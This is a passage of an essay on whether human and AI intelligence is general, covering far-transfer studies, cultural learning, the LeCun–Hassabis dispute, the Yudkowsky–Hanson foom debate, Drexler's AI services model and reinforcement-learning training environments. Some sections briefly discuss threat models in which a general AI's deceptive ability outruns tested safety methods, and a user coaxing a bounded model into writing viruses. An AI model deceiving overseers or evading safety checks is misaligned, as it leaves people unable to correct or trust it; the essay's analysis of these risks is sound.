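The chess figure comes from Sala and Gobet's 2016 analysis of 24 studies, and the music figure from their 2017 analysis of 38. The chess result looks the most promising, but no study combined random assignment with both a group that did nothing and a group that took up some other new activity. Without the group doing another activity, the gains might come from the children's excitement or their teachers' expectations. For music and working memory, Sala and Gobet found that better-designed studies tended to show smaller effects. They concluded in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) that the evidence was largely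 negative.

Chess lessons are a narrow kind of training, so these results don't rule out broad effects from other kinds. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises intelligence test scores by one to five points. School covers many subjects, and researchers still debate whether it improves a general ability or many separate skills that the tests use. The chess and education findings both fit the pattern in Gato's training, where transfer depended on what the tasks had in common.

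The average adult can do many different things mainly because the same brain has learned each of them, rather than because learning one gives a person the others.

### Culture and the two formulas

Much of what adults learn comes from other people. *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, collects evidence for this, including the case of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people made flour from a fern called nardoo. The explorers tried to do the same but left out steps that make the plant safe as a staple food, and both died while eating plenty of it. They had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha and a strong reason to learn fast, but they lacked knowledge that had taken generations to accumulate.

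In a 2007 experiment, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children and apes. The children did about as well as chimpanzees on tests about space, quantity and cause and effect, and far better on tests of social skills such as learning from a demonstration. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on Henrich's book, argues from comparisons with other species that data fundamentally limits intelligence. It argues that crows, elephants, dolphins and octopuses separately reached similar levels of intelligence, and that humans went further because they could build on what others had learned.

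Two short formulas express the disagreement about where human generality comes from:

general intelligence = general learning algorithm + data

general intelligence = learning algorithm + general data

On one view, human intelligence is general mainly because the brain could learn almost anything, and the data only determine what it happens to learn. On another, the brain may be a fairly ordinary learner, and people can do so many things because their culture contains so many things to learn. The moon landings fit either view. Humans, who evolved in Africa, solved a problem unlike anything their ancestors had faced, but they did it with the help of engineers who had already built rockets in Germany and with mathematics that other people had worked out over centuries.

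Neither formula is enough alone. A cat that lives with a family hears thousands of hours of conversation and never learns to talk, so broad data do not make up for the wrong learner. Burke and Wills starved despite having human intelligence, so the right learner also needs the right knowledge. The two formulas imply different limits on progress. If the first is closer to the truth, a better learner could use existing human knowledge to go far beyond people. If the second is, that learner would soon need new experience of the world, which takes time to collect.

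### Yudkowsky and the limits of evolution's design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known advocate of the view that advanced AI could kill everyone, said in a 2023 podcast interview that humans aren't fully general. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A fully general mind would be as good at programming as at running or throwing.
2. People find programming much harder, because evolution shaped their minds for the problems their ancestors faced.
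3. People are therefore not fully general.
4. A more general mind is possible. On meeting something unfamiliar, it could reprogram itself until it was as well adapted to that as to anything else.

The article *general intelligence* makes a similar claim about the brain, that people have to write programs using parts such as the visual cortex, which evolved for tasks like escaping from tigers. It also shows that no mind could be general without limit. Suppose someone chooses a long random string and publishes only a *hash* of it, a code computed from the string that nobody can feasibly reverse. No general reasoner could find the string, but a trivial program that already contained it could produce it.

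Yudkowsky's opponents mostly accept that people find some skills easier than others, but they disagree with him about what evolution produced. They think it gave people a learning process biased towards abilities that had been useful, rather than a fixed set of abilities. A search that tests designs on a few problems can still find one that works on many others, as engineers did when they developed the transformer for language. The opponents add that human brains probably differ from those of other primates mainly in size, rather than in having new parts. They also say that people already reprogram themselves to some extent when they read a book or run an experiment, because this changes what their brains learn from.

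The size of the human genome gives this reply some support. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each of which can carry 2 bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes in total. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, about 16,000 for every bit. Genes can't specify an adult's connections one by one, and experience must determine a great deal. However, a short set of instructions can produce elaborate specialised behaviour. Spiders build webs without being taught, and their genomes are similar in size to ours.

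The comparison with transformers shows that a design found by working on one problem can be general, but not that the brain is such a design. The rats' difficulty in connecting light with sickness shows that an evolved learner can strongly favor one cue over another, even when both are simple. Reading a book also changes only the data a programmer has, not their working memory, and the limits of working memory may be what makes programming hard.

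Yudkowsky infers something about the human learning procedure from the skills of adults, whereas his opponents describe the procedure directly. Both sides can therefore accept that the human learner is broad and biased. They still disagree about how much the bias hurts performance on modern problems and how much better a learner without it could do.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis replied on X that he was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides:

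| Point at issue | LeCun | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| What "general intelligence" means | People use it to mean human-level intelligence | An architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data |
| The human brain | Highly specialised; its generality is an illusion | Extremely general, although any finite system must specialise to some extent |
| Chess | People play badly because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory | People invented the game, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering |

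Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in 2026 that humans have neither. They use "universal intelligence" in Legg and Hutter's sense, which covers every computable environment, and take Hassabis's "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They argue that even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they doubt, its limited memory, time and attention restrict it to a tiny share of possible problems. They think people feel general because they can't perceive the problems they are unable to solve.

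Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, because programs that play far better are no longer difficult to write. They argue that if even the peak of human adaptation to chess is objectively bad, human adaptation can't be general.

The example is stronger evidence against the claim that people can learn any task to the highest possible standard than against the claim that they can learn many tasks, because it concerns the level of a skill and not the range of skills. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which people can't do at a high level. Some blind people have nevertheless learned to locate objects by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. They are much less precise than bats, but they learned a skill that human hearing didn't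 evolve for, which is what we would expect from a broad learner with modest results.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out how long computations take. With Stockfish's code and enough paper, Carlsen could do its calculations by hand and play the same moves. But at one position per minute, he would need about 133 years to get through the 70 million positions that Stockfish searched each second against AlphaZero.

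Following a program is also easier than learning it. If the brain works by computable rules, then like every computable predictor it must fail to predict some computable sequences, so it can't learn everything that is computable. Hassabis's claim is more plausible if it refers to a very wide range of learnable problems.

LeCun's claim that human intelligence isn't general also doesn't follow from the tiny share of possible problems that people can handle. A system with 10^15 bits of memory can be in at most 2^(10^15) states. If each input has just 60 yes/no features, there are 2^(2^60) possible ways to label all the inputs, or about 2^(10^18). No physical computer could represent more than a negligible fraction of these labellings, nearly all of which have no pattern. Nothing is general by this standard, so it can't distinguish people from a chess program.

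Much of the dispute comes from LeCun and Hassabis talking about different things. LeCun's chess example is about how well individual adults can perform with limited memory, while Hassabis's statement about Turing machines is about what the brain's learning procedure could do without such limits. Hassabis's examples of science and the Boeing 747 describe what culture makes possible, since nobody could build an airliner alone from scratch. Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn a wide range of things.

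Hassabis and LeCun still disagree about whether that range is wide enough to be called "general", which is partly a choice of terms. Their factual disagreement is about how quickly human learning gets worse as tasks become less like the ones people evolved for. Chess alone can't settle this. Researchers would need to compare how fast people learn many pairs of tasks, where both tasks in a pair are equally hard to compute but only one resembles something people's ancestors did. Hassabis's description of the brain would be the better one if people learned the unfamiliar tasks almost as fast, and LeCun's would be if they learned them far more slowly or not at all.

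## Arguments about advanced AI that infer one generality from the other

LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about what can be inferred from people's skills about the human learning procedure. Forecasts about advanced AI often depend on a similar inference. Some people argue that because a procedure learns with little human help, it will soon produce very broad systems. Others conclude from the gaps in today's systems that the procedure behind them can't close those gaps.

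### A simple procedure that mastered Go

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could quickly overtake the rest of the world in nearly every field, an event they called "foom". Nine years later, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took it as evidence for his side. His argument has roughly these steps:

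1. People built up their knowledge of Go over centuries and taught it to children from an early age.
2. AlphaGo Zero used none of that knowledge. It had a simpler design than earlier versions, ran on four specialised chips, and became superhuman after three days of self-play.
3. If ability depended mainly on accumulated knowledge and on special components from many companies, as Hanson thought, progress in Go should have looked different.
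4. The design of the learner therefore matters more than Hanson thought.
5. A laboratory that finds the right design could gain ability quickly in many fields at once.

Yudkowsky says that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI and that humans have some extra ingredient that makes them far more general. He argues that if progress is fast and needs little outside help even without that ingredient, it is unlikely to become slow and piecemeal once an AI has it. He adds that Go programs went from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human in about two years, although no program was improving itself.

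Hanson replied that computer science has produced many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks. Any computer can sort a list faster than a person, and linear regression makes better predictions than people do in many fields. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. He said that most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, and that engineers spend most of their effort managing the complexity. He accepted that an economy run by AI could grow much faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy.

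AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view only if Hanson's view made such a result unlikely. Suppose someone starts by considering the two views equally probable. If the result had a 50% chance on Yudkowsky's view and a 5% chance on Hanson's, the probability of Yudkowsky's view rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If it had a 40% chance on Hanson's view, the probability rises only to 56%. The second calculation seems closer to the truth, because Hanson's view already allowed for simple tools that excel at one thing. But Yudkowsky remembered Hanson saying that even a single field would need many special components, and AlphaGo Zero does count against that claim.

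The step from 4 to 5 is the weakest, because it moves from a claim about how a procedure learns one game to a claim about how many things the systems it produces can do. AlphaGo Zero could play only Go, and even AlphaZero needed a separate network for each of its three games.

#### What broad systems turned out to need

Language models have since provided better evidence, because they are broad. They support Yudkowsky's view of the learner's design, since one kind of network and one main training objective produced systems that handle law, chemistry and programming, with far less specialised machinery than Hanson expected. Yudkowsky later said that even he had been surprised by how little complexity was needed. He also concluded, more hopefully, that AI might stay around the human level for some time, since more computing power could get it there without it first learning to improve itself.

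The evidence on the role of human knowledge favours Hanson. Language models became broadly capable by learning from what people had written. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human knowledge of strategy, but self-play works in Go because a computer can apply the rules exactly and play as many games as needed. Nobody has a comparable simulator for contract law or cell biology.

Yudkowsky had anticipated a reply along these lines, writing that Hanson's defenders might now say that the world contains many facts that are slow to learn, however fast an AI thinks. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", meaning that the world ends if it is false. The assumption has turned out to be partly false. Language models absorb much of the written knowledge of many centuries in weeks or months of pre-training, so knowledge is not much of a barrier once someone has written it down. Facts can still be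 slow to learn if nobody has written them down, or if learning them requires an experiment that takes a year.

The industry also looks more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments for the large laboratories. He observes that the three leading laboratories keep overtaking each other, often within a month, and suggests that poached staff, rumours or reverse engineering stop any of them from getting far ahead. This evidence concerns competition with today's methods, and a large enough discovery could still break the pattern.

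AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine won't necessarily need a field's human tradition, or a long time to surpass it, just because the tradition is long. This conclusion applies best to fields with exact rules where a machine can practice as much as it needs. To test the rest of the argument, researchers could keep the training data fixed and change only the procedure. Large gains in dozens of unrelated fields without any new data about them would support Yudkowsky, while gains that mostly appeared after developers had added data for each field would support Hanson.

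### A threshold for general reasoning

In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky put a lot of weight on the jump in generality between other primates and humans. Thane Ruthenis develops a related idea in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), which claims that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. The argument goes as follows:

1. Some abilities are all or nothing. A computing system is Turing-complete or it isn't.
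2. People can understand any system that mathematics can describe, using pen and paper when their memory runs out.
3. Anything that acts in a world bigger than its own mind needs this ability, because each new level of description has its own rules. The rules of storytelling, for example, have little to do with the rules of grammar.
4. General intelligence is therefore one particular ability, which a system has or lacks.
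5. Once an AI acquires it, its capabilities will rise steeply in every field, including deception, and safety methods that people tested on earlier systems will fail.

A thought experiment illustrates the supposed ability. Someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe is told the rules and given an hour's notice of a game against a machine that moves at random. They would probably win without practising. They could work out, for instance, that the centre square lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and the middle of a side on only two. According to Ruthenis, animals and existing AI systems need experience to turn a new concept into good decisions, but a general intelligence can plan with it straight away.

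Ruthenis thought that the language models of 2023 lacked this ability but imitated it well. If someone tells such a model that a made-up word stands for −1 and asks for 3 plus that word, it answers 2. On this account, the model has a stored template for arithmetic with variables and puts the new word in the empty slot. It also has more abstract templates for solving equations and for doing mathematics in general, and with enough templates, almost nothing people ask is truly new to it. Ruthenis admits that the claim is hard to test from outside, because a huge stock of templates and a weak general intelligence would behave much the same.

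#### Objections to the threshold

One reader of the essay pointed out that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Rule 110, which updates each cell in a row of black and white cells based on that cell and its two neighbours, is Turing-complete. Crossing the threshold gives a system no useful skill, and later improvements come from more memory and better programs. If general intelligence works the same way, AI may have crossed its threshold decades ago without anyone noticing a jump. Ruthenis replied that general intelligence also requires a planner that can use any concept the system forms. The reader answered that researchers had already combined planning with Turing-complete models of the world, and that this had helped little compared with other changes.

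The same reader attributed the gap between humans and other animals to language and culture, which let people accumulate useful ideas over generations. This would be gradual, although it looks sudden on the scale of evolution. Ruthenis replied that culture itself requires the threshold ability, since language would be useless to an animal that couldn't plan with new concepts. The deaths of the explorers Burke and Wills are a problem for this reply, because they suggest that much of what looks like a general reasoner's power comes from what others have taught it.

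Another reader suggested a formula in which a gradual change produces something close to a threshold. Suppose each idea a system has leads on average to r further ideas. The total from one starting idea is then

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), for r below 1

| r | Total ideas |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 | No limit |

Equal increases in r bring small gains at first, then large ones, and finally growth without limit. A system with r = 0.9 is clearly more general than one with r = 0.5, so intermediate degrees of generality exist even though the last increase produces a jump. On this model, someone could reject step 4 and still fear the jump in step 5. Real growth would eventually run into limits that the formula leaves out, such as computing power.

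A third reader objected to the number of assumptions. If an argument depends on ten independent claims that are each 90% likely, all ten hold with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. The claims in this argument aren't fully independent, so the probability could be higher, but the calculation is a good reason to be cautious about step 5, which adds claims about deception and safety methods to an already uncertain theory.

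Evidence since 2023 has made the strict version of the claim harder to defend. The best ARC-AGI-3 scores rose through several intermediate values in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with an ability that a system either has or lacks. Ruthenis allows for a "weak" general intelligence that becomes more capable as it develops, and could say that these models are at different stages of development. However, if systems with the ability can score anywhere from near zero to near perfect, the threshold gives little basis for predicting what we will observe.

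Mathematics raises a stronger objection to the essay, which says that a system below the threshold won't contribute new research results and that one above it would threaten human survival. If OpenAI is right that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, then either the model is above the threshold and the catastrophe hasn't happened, or original research doesn't require crossing the threshold. A defender could reply that proving one result within an existing field takes less ability than founding a new field, but this gives up much of the claim that useful research and general intelligence come together.

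The best evidence for something like a threshold is that in-context learning appeared suddenly in one of Kirsch and colleagues' runs. But their learners did poorly on photographs, so an ability can appear suddenly and still have a limited range.

Researchers could test for a single general ability by giving models of increasing size only the rules of unfamiliar tasks in several unrelated fields, with no practice, and recording the size at which models began to succeed in each field. A single general ability should make success appear in all the fields at about the same size. Separate skills or bodies of knowledge would better explain success that appeared at a different size in each field.

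### General development and task-bound products

Ruthenis thinks that nobody can have the benefits of general intelligence in a limited form. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* argues almost the opposite. In his model, *comprehensive AI services*, a highly general development process produces systems that each do a bounded job:

1. A system can use a skill without continuing to learn, so learning can take place in the development process.
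2. Developing AI consists of tasks such as preparing data, designing networks and testing them, and AI can take over these tasks one by one. No system has to modify itself.
3. A large enough set of services, including a service that develops new ones, could do any job that people want done.
4. People can therefore have general capability without building a single general agent.
5. Such an agent would offer little extra value and more risk, so there is no good reason to build one.

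The first four steps form a coherent argument about what is possible. Drexler's example of a bounded use of broad knowledge is machine translation, which may require knowing almost anything about the world but only turns one text into another. He also argues that strong optimisation can make a system safer. If the objective covers a limited job and penalises resource use, getting better at it should make the system less likely to do anything else. Step 2 challenges the claim that automated AI research must involve an AI rewriting itself, because it describes a different way to get the same acceleration.

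It doesn't follow that companies will build AI this way. Drexler said his model was partly a description of the industry and partly a recommendation. The recommendation could be right even if everyone ignored it, but the model's accuracy as a prediction depends on step 5, a claim about what customers want and what engineers find easy.

#### Why companies build broad agents

Someone who wants to move to another country may need a lease translated, a budget, a visa form and a polite letter to a landlord. If separate services do these tasks, the person or a coordinating program has to divide up the work and give each service the information it needs. The visa may depend on a date in the lease, which the translator had no reason to flag. A broad agent that has read all the documents can notice the connection. This doesn't refute Drexler, whose model includes services that coordinate others, but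 a coordinator that understands every part of the job well enough to notice such connections is already close to a broad agent.

Integration can also be cheaper for the developer, because one network can reuse what related tasks have in common. Drexler had argued that putting many functions into one agent would only hide their complexity. Reviewing his report four years later, he conceded that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general technology was now translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions.

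Drexler also wrote in the review that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that someone would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable or safer than a well-organised set of services. He thought language models supported his services model in another way, because developers adapted them to particular jobs with fine-tuning and prompts, and a general base made specialists easier to produce.

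Some small tasks may not justify building a service. Patel recalls a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a system for it. Patel thought this missed that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training process for each small task, such as reading slides the way one laboratory prepares them. If a job consists of a hundred such tasks that change from day to day, producing narrow systems for them has to be extremely cheap to compete with one worker who learns.

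#### Bounded jobs and bounded abilities

Drexler's model fits how people used AI in 2025 and 2026 better than it fits what they built. ChatGPT combines several models with other software, as he expected, and people give models jobs with a clear end, such as writing the game *Saltline*. But the same weights could have done thousands of other jobs, and OpenAI's general model o3 outperformed its specialized programming model. Companies also train many skills into one model, instead of making a separate product from each of the environments that Patel describes, for web browsers and for financial models in Excel.

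"Task-bound" therefore has two meanings. A chess program is task-bound because it can't do anything else. A language model that a company offers as a translator is task-bound because of its instructions and perhaps some fine-tuning, and a clever user may still get it to write computer viruses. Drexler's claim that developers can separate learning from use is true in both cases, but his hope that bounded products will limit the risks is much better founded for the chess program than for the translator.

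Researchers could test how much a broad model that does some job well relies on its unrelated abilities. They would remove as many of those abilities as they can, then compare the reduced model with the original on that job, including unusual cases, at the same running cost. If the reduced model did as well, companies could sell truly narrow products made by a general process. If unusual cases kept requiring knowledge from unexpected fields, customers would have a good reason to prefer the broad model, whatever the risks.

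### Skills added one at a time

Patel's objection to training a system for every small task is also the basis of a wider argument against short forecasts for AGI:

1. People learn new software and new duties at work without a special training programme for each.
2. AI companies spend heavily on practice environments that teach models one skill after another.
3. If these companies were close to building a learner like a human, the environments would be pointless.
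4. They are therefore not close, and AGI is not imminent.

Patel considers robotics the clearest example. People can do useful work with existing robots by remote control after very little practice. The hardware is evidently good enough, and an AI that learned as humans do could take over the controls. Because no such AI exists, companies collect data from a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

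Some sceptics go further than Patel and say that the current procedure will never produce general ability. Patel expects AGI within a decade or two, and he thinks people underestimate how much it will change things, because many copies of an AGI could pool what they learn at work.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the same process in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* (2025). To improve a model in a narrow area of medicine or finance, researchers find or generate text about that area, remove low-quality passages and duplicates, and paraphrase the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build simulated websites for it to practise on. Ng writes that a model trained on nearly all of the public web still struggles to adopt some writing styles that many editors could manage. Yet he expects this piecemeal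 work, along with models' limited ability to generalise, to keep progress rapid. People who agree that the methods are slow and laborious can therefore still make very different forecasts.

#### Sutskever's two students

In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel asked the OpenAI co-founder why models seemed smarter than their economic effects implied. Sutskever gave the example of a model that fixes a bug in a program but introduces a second one. When the user complains, it apologises and brings back the first. The same model may do extremely well on difficult programming tests.

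Sutskever explains this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because that student must have some ability that didn't come from practice. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, with even more practice.

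Part of the problem is how developers choose what to train models on. In pre-training they used all the text they could get, so they hardly had to choose. For reinforcement learning they have to decide which environments to build, and Sutskever suspects that they take inspiration, perhaps unintentionally, from the tests they want a new model to do well on. If models also generalise poorly, they score well on tests but do disappointing work.

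Reinforcement learning also gets little information from each attempt. In its simplest form, the model may take thousands of steps before it receives a single grade. A pass-or-fail grade carries one bit of information if the model succeeds half the time, but only about 0.08 bits on average if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Predicting text, by contrast, gives the network something to learn from at every token. Sutskever expects developers to make more use of *value functions*, which estimate partway through an attempt whether it is going well. A chess player similarly knows that losing a piece was bad before the game ends. He thinks value functions would mainly make learning faster.

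His more basic claim is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Evolution might explain why people see and move well, but it can't explain why they also learn mathematics and programming so reliably, since neither existed for most of human history. He concludes that people have a better learning procedure. He is inferring a learner from its skills, but his inference is stronger than most because he also considers how little experience people need. He also says that a human being "is not an AGI", because people lack a great deal of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He would like to build a system that resembles a very bright 15-year-old who is ready to learn any job.

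#### What uneven skills reveal about the procedure

Gaps in a trained system's abilities are weak evidence about the procedure that produced it. The counting program, for example, had no information about the letter C because of the string it was trained on. A language model may be bad at office work because people publish finished reports but rarely record the clicking and correcting that produced them. Sutskever's suspicion about test-inspired environments is also an explanation based on training data. Blaming the procedure requires showing that a model failed to learn despite enough relevant experience, or needed far more experience than another learner would.

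Patel's third step has a different weakness. Companies might build these environments even if they had an excellent learner. Suppose a million customers each needed an hour to teach their copy of a model to use a spreadsheet. Teaching it once before release would save them a million hours. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but replies that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. This is a good point about what models lack, but it doesn't support his inference from the companies' spending, because most of the spending in his examples is on widely used skills.

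It does follow that in 2025 companies couldn't rely on their models to pick up such skills at work. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that this is changing for short tasks. But what the model learned in a game did not change its weights, so Patel's point about skills that build up over months still holds.

Patel also argues from revenue. If models were as capable as human office workers, he says, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. He considers slow adoption a poor explanation for the lower spending, because firms hire and train new people all the time. But revenue measures how useful the current systems are, not whether the same procedure would produce more useful ones with more or better data.

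#### Thousands of environments

The history of language models gives a reason to expect that piecemeal training could come to produce general capabilities. Before GPT-3, developers usually pre-trained a model on text and then fine-tuned it for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt, mainly because it was bigger and had trained on more text. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, predict the same change in reinforcement learning. They agree that its results generalise poorly so far, and attribute this to the small number of training environments.

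DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company, trained on an estimated 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need 50,000 hours, or almost six years without a break, to do them. Developers would need about a thousand times more tasks, or roughly 6,000 years' worth, to use as much computing power on reinforcement learning as the largest models use on pre-training. By comparison, one person would have needed an estimated tens of thousands of years to write GPT-3's training text.

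Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, so Barnett and colleagues propose *replication training*, in which a model receives a detailed description of an existing program and must write one that behaves identically. The original program supplies the correct answers, and the internet contains plenty of software to copy. The work would train a model to read instructions closely, notice its own mistakes and keep going for a long time. They admit that good tests are hard to write and that copying software is an unusual job. They also doubt that the method would automate all work, since a model could excel at programming and still manage poorly. Their company, Mechanize, builds such training environments, so it has an interest in the prediction.

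Kirsch and colleagues and Oh and colleagues both found that a larger range of training tasks produced better learners, which makes the prediction plausible. But a learner can still be limited to the kinds of tasks it was trained on, so the variety of training environments probably matters more than their number. For example, a model trained for ten thousand years to copy existing software may be able to pick up any programming task but be no better than before at negotiating a lease.

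The record of scaling is also disputed. Patel cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing power to give a boost like the one between two GPT generations, whereas Barnett and colleagues have a thousandfold increase in mind. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* considers the reply that earlier environments were bad and that good ones will bring a leap, but concludes that progress is unlikely to outpace the existing trend. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, however, say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and credit 18 months of gains to reinforcement learning and other later training. If they are right, this training has already achieved a lot, but it is still unclear how much of the gain extended to skills for which nobody had built an environment.

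#### Specialists on demand

Some people who expect AGI soon accept that models learn inefficiently but think it won't matter for long. They argue that companies need to train models in only one difficult skill, AI research, because millions of copies of the resulting researcher could then find a better learning procedure. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He also argues that companies wouldn't be teaching their models skills such as making slides if they believed in this plan.

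His doubt is reasonable, but an automated researcher might not need to learn like a child. AlphaZero learned far less efficiently than any human player and still found better moves. AI research resembles a game in that a program can train a small network and measure the result within hours. It is less clear that methods that work on small networks will work on large ones, or that measurable results capture what makes a good learner.

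Automated research could also help without any such discovery, by building a practice environment for each job as it comes up. Suppose a technician spends 100 hours a year on the biologist's slides at $40 an hour, for a total of $4,000. If engineers charge $50,000 to train a system for this, it would take more than 12 years to pay for itself, but if an AI can do it for $500, it would take less than seven weeks. Each system would be narrow, but the process that makes them would be very general, as in Drexler's model.

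Critics reply that building a training environment requires knowing the field. To train an AI to identify macrophages on microscope slides, for example, someone has to decide what counts as a macrophage, and outside mathematics, programming and games there is seldom a simple rule for grading answers. An AI that has never worked in the laboratory would have to ask a biologist, and answering its questions might eventually take her as long as doing the job herself. The difficulty of adding a new skill would therefore depend less on computing power than on how much of an expert's time it takes. Other critics go further and say that the only real source of problems to train on is slow contact with the world, so no amount of research inside a data centre could produce ability in every field.

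Researchers could test the main disagreement by leaving one kind of work, such as bookkeeping, out of the practice environments. They could train the same base model on ten, a hundred and a thousand increasingly varied environments, then measure how many hours of supervised bookkeeping each version needed to reach a professional standard. If the hours kept falling towards what a new employee needs, piecemeal training would be producing a general learner, as Barnett and colleagues expect. If they levelled off far above that, Patel and Sutskever would be right that the procedure needs to change. Even an AI that needed many hours of practice could make bookkeeping cheap to automate if it set up the practice itself, so the researchers should also record how many hours of an accountant's time the training took.

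## Making narrow systems with general methods, and defining generality in law

A company that trains an AI bookkeeper may not want it to know any chemistry. A narrower system can be cheaper to run, and it can't help anyone with tasks it can't do. The company could train a new network on bookkeeping alone, remove unwanted skills from a broad network, or leave unwanted subjects out of the training data.

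### Narrow skills that need broad training

Training a new network on one task worked for AlphaZero, but in *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) designed a toy task on which this approach fails.

Each input is a string of zeros and ones. The first four digits are switches, and each switch corresponds to four fixed positions among the other 64. When one switch is on, the network has to determine whether the number of ones at that switch's positions is odd or even. When all four are on, it has to do this for all 16 positions together. The network has to learn which positions matter.

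The 16-position task is very hard to learn directly because a near miss provides no information. A network that uses 15 of the right positions is still correct only half the time, since the last one can always flip the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has already learned the four small tasks can combine their answers:

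| Switch | Its four bits | Number of ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1011 | 3 (odd) |
| 2 | 0110 | 2 (even) |
| 3 | 1000 | 1 (odd) |
| 4 | 1110 | 3 (odd) |

Three of the four groups are odd, and three is an odd number, so the total must be odd too. (It is nine.)

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four small tasks and the combined one, and 27 learned the combined task, typically within 200 million examples. They also trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. The target skill was narrow, but the networks learned it only when they were trained on other skills as well.

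Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and don't claim that every narrow skill works this way. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a huge collection of text. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on AI policy, Aguirre (2025) uses the same example to make nearly the opposite point. Aguirre argues that driving is nominally one task, but a car needs extensive knowledge of the world before it is reliable enough to be safe.

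The extra tasks in the experiment were components of the target task. The experiment is therefore a good reason to train a coding assistant on logic and arithmetic, but much weaker evidence that it has to learn Roman history.

### Cutting a broad network down

If a skill does need broad training, a developer could train a broad network first and remove the rest afterwards. *Pruning* deletes units from a trained network. To decide which units to delete, Michaud and colleagues gave each one a score:

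score of a unit = | average loss on the wanted task without the unit − average loss with it |

They deleted the lowest-scoring units first, then trained the network a little more to repair the damage. This would work perfectly if each skill had its own units.

In practice the skills overlapped. The researchers trained networks on two unrelated families of the odd-or-even tasks, then tried to keep the skill for only one. Even when they pruned as much as they could without losing the skill they wanted, they could often recover part of the other. How much the two skills overlapped depended on the network's random starting weights.

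A change to the training objective helped. Before pruning, they trained the network further on the wanted task to reduce

loss + λ × Σ √(sum of the squared weights of a unit), summing over all units

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A unit with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5λ. The penalty in AlphaZero's formula pulls less and less as the weights shrink, but this one pulls equally hard until the whole unit reaches zero. Units that contributed nothing to the wanted task therefore disappeared. The researchers could then prune more heavily, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

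They also compared pruning with distillation from a large network and training from scratch, two other ways to make a small specialist. One task was to recognise only the even digits in MNIST, with at least 97% accuracy. For a given size, pruning a network that knew all ten digits generally took fewer examples than either alternative. Only pruning could reliably produce networks with fewer than 25 hidden units.

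The other task was to predict the text of Python programs. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, and compared it with new networks trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama model. At the same size, the pruned model needed much less Python data to reach the same loss, but the comparison excludes the data used to pre-train it. The result is useful to someone who already has a general model, but it doesn't show whether training one just to prune it would be worthwhile.

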